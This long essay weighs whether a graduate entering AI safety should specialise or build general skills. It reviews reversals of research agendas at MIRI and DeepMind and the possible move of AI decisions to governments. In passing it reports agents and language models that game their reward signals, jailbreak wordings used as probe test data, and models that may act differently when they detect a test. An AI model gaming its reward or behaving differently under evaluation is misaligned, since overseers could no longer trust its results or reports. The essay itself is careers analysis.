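The model assigns no value to the work people do while building general skills. But in her second offer, the graduate would run projects and hire people almost from the start. If each of those three years is worth a third as much as a year of specialist work, the generalist gains the equivalent of one specialist year in both scenarios. With a ten-year window and a four-year retraining time, this halves the break-even chance from 50% to 25%. If those years were worth two-thirds as much as specialist ones, the generalist would do as well as the specialist even if priorities held. However, a trainee specialist may also do some useful work, so only the difference between the two counts. General skills look much better if the graduate can build them in a job that already helps AI safety than if she has to spend three years in an unrelated one.

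A generalist who takes only two years to specialise may also never know the subject as well as someone who took three or four. If she is only 90% as productive from then on, the break-even chance rises from 50% to about 63%. It would rise further in work where only someone with deep knowledge would notice a mistake, as in the earlier example of the random network.

The model also weights every year equally. But the specialist's two extra years come between years 3 and 5 if priorities hold, while the generalist's come between years 5 and 7 if priorities reverse. The median discount rate in 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey of organisation leaders was 41% a year. At that rate, the specialist's extra years are worth about twice as much as the generalist's, and the break-even chance of a reversal rises to about 67%. At 12% a year, the low end of the survey's answers, it is about 56%.

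Personal fit can change the result in either direction. Suppose the graduate is so good at interpretability that a year of her work on it is worth one and a half years of her work on anything else. If priorities hold, both routes lead to interpretability, but the specialist route gives her two more years of it, so the break-even chance rises from 50% to 60%. If she is a gifted manager instead, she may achieve enough during the three general years to make starting with them the better choice. The model also assumes that all her uncertainty is about priorities, so it leaves out the value of finding out which kind of work suits her better.

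Finally, priorities may reverse more than once, as on Bostrom's deliberation ladder. Suppose that after year 3 they reverse every four years. A specialist who needs four years to retrain each time would have no time for useful work before the next reversal. A generalist who needs two could work for two years out of every four. This is the best case for general skills, but it assumes that she can change speciality as quickly the third time as the first. After several years of full-time research, she may have lost whatever made her quick to retrain, and she would then be in much the same position as the specialist.

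## How often research agendas in AI safety have been overturned

A break-even chance of 50% or 67% helps the graduate only if she has some idea how likely a reversal is. AI safety has few well-documented reversals, and they range from giving up a technique to giving up a whole programme of research.

It helps to separate methods, agendas and fields. A method is a technique, such as the one the graduate's first offer would teach her. An agenda is a research plan with a goal that several methods might serve, such as explaining everything a network computes. A field is the wider area, such as interpretability or technical safety research as a whole. If her method failed, she could probably learn another fairly soon and keep her colleagues, but if her whole field lost its point, she would have to start over in a different one.

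### From mathematics to politics at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit founded in 2000, has changed its mind more openly than most organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-founders first wanted to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment, the problem of making such systems pursue goals that are good for people. The founders now saw danger in what they had been trying to speed up, which is a change of sign in Bostrom's terms.

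*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's chief executive (Bourgon, 2024), lists the organization's successive priorities. From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities of people concerned about threats to humanity's survival. In 2013 it turned to mathematical work on agent foundations. From 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on new research directions that needed more engineering, and since 2023 it has put policy and communications first.

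The 2017 programme is the clearest case of an agenda that its own founders judged a failure. They hoped to find a new basis for AI that would be easier to align and wouldn't rely on the training methods behind modern machine learning. At the end of 2019 they still reported steady progress, though they were disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), the executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong, but he thought they were moving too slowly for a field with a deadline.

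MIRI's leaders lost hope in the programme in less than four years, then spent about two more looking for a replacement. Some of the staff left because MIRI was dropping the work that had particularly suited them. Others tried to rescue the old research or moved to different experiments. Of the people whose work MIRI described in the same report, Buck Shlegeris went on to lead Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and Evan Hubinger later led a research team at the AI company Anthropic.

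According to Bourgon, MIRI chose policy and communications because its leaders had become less hopeful about technical solutions and more hopeful about public opinion. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. Politicians and the public also took the risk of extinction more seriously than the leaders had expected. At a 2023 Senate forum, for example, the majority leader opened by asking attendees how likely they thought a disaster was.

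The older agenda, agent foundations, ended differently. MIRI (2024) announced that the team working on it would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. Nobody had shown that the mathematics was wrong, and the announcement praised much of it. So an agenda can lose its main backer because the backer's timelines have shortened, even if the research is going as well as before.

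When Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the team's closure, and then on applying for grants and looking for work. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly as before rather than switch, and he mostly planned to do that. His main question was under what conditions an AI that can rewrite itself would keep the properties that make it safe. He also hoped to publish more, because secret research at MIRI had left him feeling burned out and he thought it had slowed the work by cutting researchers off from feedback.

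Demski lost his employer and several months of work, but he didn't think he had lost his reason for doing the research, so in his view he had not been through a reversal. Soares and Yudkowsky had been through one, although they knew much the same facts. Other researchers took a middle position, agreeing that MIRI's own projects were unlikely to succeed but remaining hopeful about mathematical approaches that MIRI had never tried.

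MIRI redirected its budget to its new priorities more easily than it redirected its staff. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, when it was mainly a research organisation, and about $7.1 million in a year devoted largely to a bestselling book about the dangers of superintelligence (MIRI, 2025). Soares and Yudkowsky were able to write the book and join a communications team of about seven partly because they had been explaining their views in public for years. But for the rest of its new work, MIRI was looking for researchers, people with policy experience, and writers who could make dense technical ideas accessible.

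One reader of Bourgon's update had predicted this difficulty, pointing out that MIRI had presumably recruited its staff for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment. In a footnote, a staff member disagreed with the new strategy. They thought research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that MIRI could use its experience with agent foundations to help regulators set safety standards.

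MIRI's technical governance team works mostly without the mathematics of agents, on questions such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power that companies use to train the most advanced models. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) mentions six new papers by the team for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. Writing careful technical papers seems to have remained a valuable skill at MIRI even as theorems about self-modifying agents became much less useful there.

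### From toy environments to language models

Around 2020, researchers across AI safety began to study a different kind of AI. No single organisation decided on this change, so the date is approximate. In the late 2010s, many of them had expected advanced AI to be an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for the results. They looked for early signs of problems in small artificial worlds, such as grids and video games. In a well-known example from 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, because that earned more points than finishing the race.

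Then companies trained language models on huge amounts of text, and these models could do many different tasks. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Researchers studying how capable AI systems might misbehave could now experiment on one directly, so they had much less reason to build a small substitute. Within about three years, toy environments went from the usual place to test safety ideas to a minor one.

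One agenda survived the change almost intact. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated figure to do a backflip without writing a formula for one. They showed people pairs of short clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. A separate neural network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions became the score that the figure was trained to raise. Researchers later used almost the same procedure with pairs of written answers, and it became a standard way to train chatbots. Someone who knew the physics simulator well would have found little use for that knowledge in the later work.

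Much of the older agenda remains in a postdoctoral researcher's *Technical AI Safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*. The taxonomy lists this kind of training from human feedback alongside inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach that tries to infer people's goals from their behavior, under the heading of teaching models objectives that suit humans. The shared heading suggests that the problem outlasted the systems on which people first studied it, though it doesn't show that the two approaches are equally active.

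Jan Leike's career followed the same path. In 2020, MIRI listed a paper he had written at DeepMind with MIRI research associate Stuart Armstrong and others, about how an agent might manipulate the process by which it learns what to value. By 2023 he was co-leading a large effort at OpenAI to align AI systems much more capable than people. Leike is unusually successful, and a less established researcher whose reputation rested on one simulated environment may have found the change much harder.

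Some of the older knowledge also became more useful again, so a researcher who judged it worthless in 2021 would have been right for only a few years. Companies now use reinforcement learning to make language models better at programming and mathematics, and the models sometimes find ways to score well without doing what their trainers wanted. Someone who spent 2018 studying the boat and similar examples would recognise the problem.

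### Sparse autoencoders

The closest case to the graduate's first offer is sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into pieces much as her method does. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as cake. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activity accurately with few features, but this doesn't guarantee that the features will be useful for any particular job.

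Sparse autoencoders looked very promising in 2023, when two papers showed that many of the features they found made sense to people. About a year before it changed its priorities, the Google DeepMind interpretability team's two main goals were to scale them to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported that the method had done badly on a practical test, and that they were giving fundamental research on it a lower priority for the moment.

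The team had wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a model. The usual tool is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network, with weights learned from labelled examples. A probe can do well in training by relying on accidental patterns, such as a phrase that happened to appear in most of the harmful requests, and then fail on new requests. The team thought a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to do this.

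The team tested the probes on requests unlike those used in training. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the experiment, these contained new jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. The probes built on sparse autoencoders did worse, although the team had expected them to have an advantage on this kind of test.

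*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion from many more datasets. On average, probes using autoencoder features did worse than simple logistic regression in every kind of condition tested. Simpler tools could also do about as well at some other jobs for which autoencoders had seemed promising, such as finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data. The results do not rule out that the method could be useful for other tasks. The two studies are not entirely independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

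*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* gives an unusually frank account of how the researchers changed their minds. Several times they found a promising result, looked hard for a strong simple method to compare it with, and saw the SAEs' advantage disappear. They found this discouraging because, they wrote, "we really wanted SAEs to win!" Someone with the same hope who looked less hard could easily have published the promising results.

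If the graduate had taken a job on sparse autoencoders at the end of 2023, she would have been about fifteen months into her two years of training when DeepMind's report appeared. But she would already have known how to collect a large model's internal activations and fit a probe to them. The DeepMind team had also written up some of its engineering solutions for other interpretability researchers, noting that they weren't specific to sparse autoencoders.

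### A change of agenda, or only of tools

Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, also changed his mind about what interpretability was for. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he said he no longer hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models. He thought picking up most of the concepts a model uses, most of the time, would still help if combined with other safety techniques. In December 2025 his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the past year. It would now choose problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress on practical test tasks.

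The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or fitting a probe, and designing something new only when these fail. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still leaves room for curiosity-driven research, but suggests setting a time limit on it and then testing its findings on a practical task. Nanda began *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after publication, with case studies that had influenced his thinking, so the change seems to owe something to what had worked elsewhere as well as to the method's failure.

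Other researchers don't accept that the old agenda has failed. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that work on fully understanding neural networks has made plenty of progress and has found simpler, more accurate descriptions of the small circuits inside them. Its author thinks understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before developing their theories.

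DeepMind's team lost confidence in a method within about two years and changed its agenda within about another nine months. Interpretability research continued after both changes, and Arb Research's 2025 review already lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda. The team kept its leader and continued to use probes, experiments on a model's internal activity and much of its engineering. But detailed knowledge of how to train and improve sparse autoencoders lost most of its value, at least for people on that team.

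### Teams that close while the problem remains

Researchers can also lose their positions without anyone changing their mind about the science. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to solve the alignment problem for much more capable AI within four years. It disbanded the team the following year, after the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left. MIRI reported at the time that Leike said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

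In August, Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* a former researcher's claim that nearly half of OpenAI's staff who had once focused on long-term AI safety had left. This was one insider's count, but it suggests that the change affected far more people than the failure of most methods would. Leike moved to Anthropic and continued similar research, so his skills were as useful as before.

Smaller organisations change direction too. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to prevent very large amounts of suffering in the future. In 2025 it refocused its research on the personas that AI models adopt and on ways for agents to bargain that leave none of them worse off, according to a summary of *Center on Long-Term Risk Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025*. The shift followed major leadership changes, so some of it may have reflected who was in charge rather than new evidence.

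These cases show that a team can close without its agenda having failed. The graduate needs different protection against each. If her team closes, savings and a good reputation among other interpretability researchers may help her more than a second profession would. If her agenda fails everywhere, that reputation will be less useful and general skills will matter more.

### A rough rate

Four agendas in the cases have reasonably clear dates. One way to estimate a rate is to add up the years that people pursued each agenda, then divide the number of times main backers dropped an agenda by that total. DeepMind's 2023 date is approximate, and learning from human preferences never had just one backer.

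| Agenda | Years | Did its main backers drop it? | Does anyone still pursue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations at MIRI | 11 (2013–2024) | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI's 2017 research directions | 4 (2017–2020) | Yes | Unclear |
| Learning from human preferences | 9 (2017–2026) | No | Yes |
| Full reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind | 2 (2023–2025) | Yes | Yes |

That makes three losses in 26 years of work, or about one every nine years. If they happen at random at this rate, the chance that an agenda loses its main backers within five years is

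1 − e^(−5 × 3/26)

which is about 44%. Over the three years that it might take the graduate to specialise, it is about 29%, which is below the break-even chance of 50% for someone who would need four years to retrain.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a reversal. At most one of the four agendas has ended everywhere. If we count only that one as a loss, and include the years since 2024 and 2025 in which other people continued the two that MIRI and DeepMind dropped, there is one loss in 29 years in total, or about a 16% chance that an agenda ends within five years. This stricter count is closer to what would force the graduate to start again, but it may be too strict, because an agenda can become a poor choice for most people while a few still pursue it.

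MIRI's history suggests a higher rate. Its main priority changed about five times in its first 23 years, and at that rate an organisation would have roughly a two-in-three chance of at least one change in any five years. However, MIRI abandons its plans unusually readily. Bourgon writes that if a belief or strategy turns out to be wrong, the organisation should drop it. An agenda spread over many universities has no chief executive who could make that decision.

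These figures are all very uncertain. Even if the four agendas were a random sample, three losses in 26 years would be compatible with a five-year chance of loss from about 11% to 81%. Two of the three losses also came from the same two people at MIRI, whose views on timelines affected both losses.

The sample isn't random either. These agendas are well known partly because a famous organisation dropped them and explained why, so the figure of 44% may be too high. But small projects often stop without anyone writing about it, and leaving them out makes reversals look rarer. It isn't obvious which error is larger.

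Annual lists of agendas might give a better estimate. Arb Research's 2025 review was the third of its kind and covered about 70 agendas. Arb moves agendas that seem inactive to a list called the Graveyard, usually after checking with the people involved. But it also splits and merges agendas from year to year, so an entry can disappear while the research continues.

A review can also leave out an agenda that is still active. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* noticed that his agenda had been in the previous year's list but was missing from the new one. He was still working on it, and the reviewers put it back. Anyone counting missing entries as failures would have counted his. A fairer study would take every agenda in the first review, from 2023, ask the researchers what had happened to it, and count the failures after five years, so it could not be finished before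 2028.

A February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders covered where resources should go, but a single survey can't show how often such views change. To count reversals, people would also need to agree on what makes an agenda promising. The DeepMind team asks whether an approach beats simple alternatives on a practical task, while its critics think some of the best research would fail that test for years. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether the same results showed a reversal.

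### Which skills survived

The cases fit the idea that reversals are common for methods and rare for fields. Sparse autoencoders and toy environments both lost much of their importance within a few years, while interpretability and technical safety research continued to grow. This difference is partly arithmetic, because a field ends only if nearly all its agendas do. If a field had five agendas, each with an independent 44% chance of ending within five years, the chance that all five would end is less than 2%. The real chance is higher because agendas can fail for a common reason, such as the shorter timelines that turned MIRI's leaders against two of their own agendas.

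Research engineering skills remained useful when priorities changed within technical research. Engineers could apply their knowledge of training networks to both game-playing agents and language models, and the DeepMind team could use its tools for looking inside a model with or without sparse autoencoders. The graduate could learn these skills in her first job, so the failure of her method would set her back less than its narrowness suggests.

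MIRI's case is much less encouraging for people with research skills. When its leaders gave up on technical solutions, they needed writers and people who understood government, and most of a mathematician's training wasn't useful for that work. Some researchers could move into technical governance, but Demski and his colleagues mostly wanted to continue their research elsewhere. Reversals this large seem to be rarer, but they are the ones that would have clearly favored someone with a record in policy or communications.

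The researchers who tested sparse autoencoders also looked for the strongest simple alternative before believing a good result, a habit that would be useful in almost any agenda. The graduate could do the same from her first month in the interpretability job. If she learned to build linear probes alongside the group's own method, she would find out sooner whether that method added anything, and she would already know how to use its most likely replacement.

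## What happens to skills when power moves from AI companies to governments

MIRI turned to politics because its leaders changed their minds, but an equally large reversal could come from outside the field if governments took over decisions that AI companies now make. Ministries also need managers and writers, so general skills could be a good hedge against this, but only if governments could put such people to work soon after gaining the power.

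### Who decides in late 2026

In June 2026, the American government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, citing national security. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the block lasted nearly three weeks, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had dealt with the government's concerns. So officials can already stop a leading company from offering a model, at least for a while.

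Governments also control part of the supply of computing power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. In November, the department issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers renting restricted chips in data centres outside China.

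The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026, and it can fine the companies that make them. American states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by a trade group that opposes many of their laws, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Reuters reported in September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The investigation or the dialogue could lead to new limits on the companies, but neither imposes any itself.

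Companies still make most decisions about training and releasing models. An executive order from June 2026 sets up classified government tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The government can ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before any other outsider gets them, but participation is voluntary, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. The administration has not said how it will monitor what they do, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. OpenAI made its own decision to pause training of its latest models that month, a pause the AP reported at the time.

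This could change quickly. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and many of them have promised to investigate AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bills Congress might pass. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Another bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

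But the president, who has resisted tighter regulation, will still be in office, and Crowell & Moring's lawyers think the scope and timing of any new laws are uncertain. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law when Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on a debate in Washington at the start of December. The graduate should therefore treat a large shift of power to governments as a serious possibility, but not something that has already happened.

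### How new government bodies find their staff

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on what he calls "super intelligence". Two weeks later, the Attorney General set up a task force to coordinate the Justice Department's cases on AI misuse. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, the FBI and the department's existing divisions each send a representative, and the task force took over the staff of an earlier one. Two weeks left little time for an outsider to apply, pass a background check and start work.

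The White House staffed its own new body in much the same way. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, was already Director of National Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the administration was also planning in October to bring in three senior officials from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISSI is the small Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models. The three would report to the director of the White House's science and technology office and to the National Cyber Director.

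The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for improving the June executive order also relies on people already in place. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, both set the test and decide which models meet the threshold. As an outside check, the Federation suggests a few government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. It argues that the extra cost would be manageable because these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

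This suggests that a government acting in a hurry uses the people it already has. The dispute over Anthropic's models took less than three weeks, which is too short for anyone to change careers. An official who understood the models could have advised Lutnick on whether the company's changes were good enough, but a better-qualified person at a charity would probably not have been consulted.

Governments can also create new bodies, which then have to hire staff. The UK's AI Security Institute recruited many of its researchers from outside the civil service after it was founded in 2023. If Congress created a new AI safety agency with a large budget, the agency would probably need technical staff, lawyers, managers and writers at once, and people with general skills would have a much better chance of being hired.

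However, the budget may not be large. AP reports that CAISSI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart. If each employee cost $250,000 including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. At the same cost per employee, the British budget would pay for about 320. A government could gain the power to stop any model in the country and still have only a few dozen jobs for people who want to influence how it uses that power.

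### What governments look for

Some government jobs have requirements unrelated to skill. Most American federal jobs and most security clearances are open only to citizens, and a clearance can take many months. EU institutions normally hire citizens of member states, and Britain usually expects people who need clearance to have lived there for several years. If the graduate is an Indian citizen working in California, she can't work for the NSA, however much management experience she has.

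A security clearance matters more if governments treat AI mainly as a security problem. The June order classifies the threshold for its tests, so an expert without a clearance can't learn what she would be measuring. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that choosing Clayton and the Pentagon's chief technology officer for the Super Intelligence Force showed the administration was treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. Toh thinks this is bad for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Under this approach, someone with a clearance and modest technical knowledge may also have more leverage than a much better researcher without one.

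A candidate's past employer can also count against her. Collin Burns became director of CAISI in April 2026 and left within a week. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Officials may care much less about where a junior engineer has worked than about the background of someone in such a prominent post. Still, the companies that make advanced models are the best places to learn about them, so a person may have to choose between gaining that knowledge and staying acceptable to a government that distrusts her employer.

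Deep technical skill is also scarce. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to test AI agents, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely they act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier tests would have checked only whether it made the right booking, but the agent might have made a serious mistake along the way that a tester would see only by looking at every step. A government that wants to test agents therefore needs people who can invent good tests as well as people who can run them.

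Governments need specialists, some of whom know little about machine learning. *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, recommends learning about AI in countries that might develop large projects of their own and are hard for outsiders to understand. Such knowledge would help with the chip licences. According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times found that some of the Chinese companies the Commerce Department had approved were tied to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. An analyst who could trace the owners of a Chinese company might have noticed these ties before the department approved the sales. This narrow skill would become more valuable as the government took more control over chips.

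### Time served

In *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*, Karnofsky treats politics and bureaucracy as a separate aptitude from running organisations. A good operations manager helps an organisation achieve goals she already shares, but an official who wants to reduce risks from AI may have to persuade an institution to address a problem it has neglected. To do that, she needs a senior position or an influential network inside it.

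Karnofsky thinks how far people advance in such institutions depends largely on how long they stay and how consistently they meet expectations, including unwritten ones. So he suggests choosing an institution where one could be fairly happy for a long time while following its rules. Almost any job there is then a reasonable start, whether or not it involves the problem one cares about. He also suggests asking older colleagues how long they took to reach the kind of post one wants, and trying a junior role before paying for a graduate degree, because people can spend years at a policy school without learning much about the job.

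His blog post says that jobs in government and at think tanks that advise it suit generalists, but likewise warns that they will probably take a long time to have an impact. It adds that working on other technology issues in government could be a good way into AI later. For example, a person who joined a telecoms office in 2023 could have learned how her department drafts rules, earned some trust and moved to AI work when it became urgent.

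This makes general skills a weaker hedge than they seem. Suppose the graduate spends five years managing projects at a charity, and then power moves to the Commerce Department. She is now a better manager, but she has never worked in the department. An equally able person who joined it five years earlier has contacts, a clearance and a record of meeting its expectations, which even a talented newcomer can't acquire in a few months.

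But time spent at an institution is valuable only if the institution keeps its influence. CAISI, which had seemed the natural place to test advanced models for the American government, lost two directors in three months in 2026, and the White House left it out of a new programme on AI and cybersecurity. By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Chris Fall, the second director to leave, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked at the Office of Naval Research, but his long government career did not keep him in the post. The plan to move three senior officials to the White House, however, would take them closer to the decisions than CAISI ever was, so staying seems to have been a good choice for them, though not necessarily for their colleagues.

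It is also hard to know which institution to join. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to the Commerce Secretary, while the AI Kill Switch Act, which Crowell & Moring also describe, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The executive order relies on the NSA, and two other proposals would create a new agency. Someone who joined one department as a hedge could see the power go to a different one. Her knowledge of how government works would help her move, but she would lose some of her standing.

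### A manager, an evaluator and a civil servant

Imagine that Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act, and the government wants help within months. Three people apply. One has spent six years running projects at non-profits. Another has spent six years designing tests of dangerous abilities in AI models. The last has spent twelve years in the Commerce Department, mostly on export controls, and has a clearance but no technical training. Rough guesses at how soon each could do useful work are as follows:

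| | Can use at once | Must acquire | Useful after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Planning, hiring, clear writing | Clearance, government procedure, some knowledge of AI | 1 to 2 years |
| Evaluations specialist | Designing tests and interpreting their results | Clearance, and a sense of what officials can act on | 6 to 12 months |
| Civil servant | Procedure, contacts, clearance | Enough knowledge of AI to tell good advice from bad | Weeks for drafting rules, 1 year for judging technical claims |

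The manager comes last mainly because she doesn't know the rules she would need to follow to use her skills in government. At a charity, she could decide on Monday to hire someone and make an offer on Friday, but in a government department she would first have to learn how to define the post, advertise it and get the money approved. The civil servant already knows how to do this, though the manager would probably learn it faster than most people.

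The civil servant, by contrast, would know what form the order lifting the suspension should take, but if a company assured her that it had fixed a dangerous fault, she would not know whether to believe it. She and the evaluator could do far more together than either could alone. This supports the portfolio view, because the field needs some people already in each kind of post.

The ranking can change with what the new body has to do. If it had to grow from 40 people to 400 in a year, it would badly need people who could hire and organise, and the manager might be the most useful of the three. The manager would have little to do if the body only had to answer one urgent question about a model.

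In the invented numbers from Todd's comparison, the specialist would achieve 10 if priorities held and 3 if they reversed, while the generalist would achieve 6 either way. The break-even chance of a reversal was therefore 57%. If the generalist would achieve only 4 once governments were in charge, because she had no clearance or contacts there, the break-even chance would rise to 80%.

Now compare the specialist with someone who joined the government at the start. While companies make the decisions, the official achieves only 2. If power moves after she has become fairly senior, she achieves 10. Her choice is then better if the chance of the shift is above

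8/(8 + 7)

or about 53%, so a government post is a better hedge against this particular reversal than general skills are. But if power moves while she is still junior and she achieves only 5, her break-even chance is also 80%. Joining the government as a hedge is therefore much more attractive to someone who expects the shift to come in ten years than to someone who expects it in two.

The effect of the shift also depends on the specialty. An expert in testing models might achieve 7 after the shift instead of 3, because companies, outside auditors and governments all need tests. A generalist who achieved 6 before the shift and 4 after it would then do worse than this expert both before and after it, so general skills would not hedge against it. The graduate's single interpretability method is more exposed. If she took the first offer, she could reduce the risk by learning to use her method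 to answer questions an official might ask, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

This comparison leaves out some risks to evaluators. Logan Koepke, of the non-profit Upturn, told AP that the role of government testers is unclear if companies also set up their own evaluations or hire outside firms. The companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. A tester who moves into government may gain the power to demand access but lose the freedom to publish, which might leave her with little public work from those years to show another employer.

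### People who crossed over quickly

Some people have moved into government, or gained influence over AI policy, much faster than this account suggests. Doug Fiefia, a technology sales manager who had worked at Google and the business software company Workday, joined Utah's House of Representatives in January 2025. In his first year he wrote a law that requires social media companies to let users take their data to rival services. In his second year he wrote a bill that would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents.

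Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill went on to clear a House committee without a dissenting vote, but died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there to oppose it. In June, Fiefia won almost 70% of the vote in a primary against a sitting state senator. He told the December panel that he planned to bring the bill back.

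Fiefia needed no machine-learning expertise to do this, and his time in sales may have helped him more than a doctorate would have. Winning an election also lets people skip some of the years they would have to spend in a bureaucracy, but most people can't count on winning one. His AI bill failed, partly because people with more power opposed it. His case shows that someone with general skills can put a proposal before a legislature within two years, but it is weaker evidence that such a person can get it passed.

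Scott Wiener wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator and won a seat in Congress in November. He will arrive in Washington with detailed proposals for independently verified safety standards, fines and protection for whistleblowers. Because he is moving from one legislature to another, he can keep using what he knows about drafting AI laws and building support for them.

Clayton is perhaps the best example of a generalist in a senior post. He has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He was a Wall Street lawyer for many years, then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and later led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan. He became intelligence director on 3 August 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Two months later, Trump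 confirmed him as head of the new force and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do.

Clayton's judgement and experience of running large institutions arguably got him the job, which supports the case for general skills. But he also had the president's trust and was already one of the most senior people in the government. The graduate could develop similarly broad skills far more easily than she could reach a similar position, and without that position she would not have been a candidate.

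Technical specialists have moved into government too. Paul Christiano, who worked on the experiment in which a simulated figure learned to do a backflip, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for a senior research post at the British institute. Both were already well known in the field, so less prominent researchers can't infer much about their own prospects from these moves. But the moves do show that governments sometimes value deep knowledge of alignment research enough to hire people who have spent their careers outside government.

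Fellowships may offer less well-known people a way into government. The post on Karnofsky's blog mentions two, one from Open Philanthropy and one from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the American government. A fellow can learn how an office works and meet the people who hire for it without committing to ten years in a bureaucracy. Before accepting a place, she may want to ask how many former fellows still work in government two or three years later, because a programme is much less useful as a hedge if most of its fellows leave.

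Networks can help people move between industry and government, but their value depends on who is in power. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists and lawyers after the November elections, before its chief executive was due to testify to Congress. A lobbyist who knew only Republicans was then less useful to Nvidia, even though her skills hadn't changed. Career officials are usually less exposed to elections than political staff, which is one reason a cautious person might prefer the civil service.

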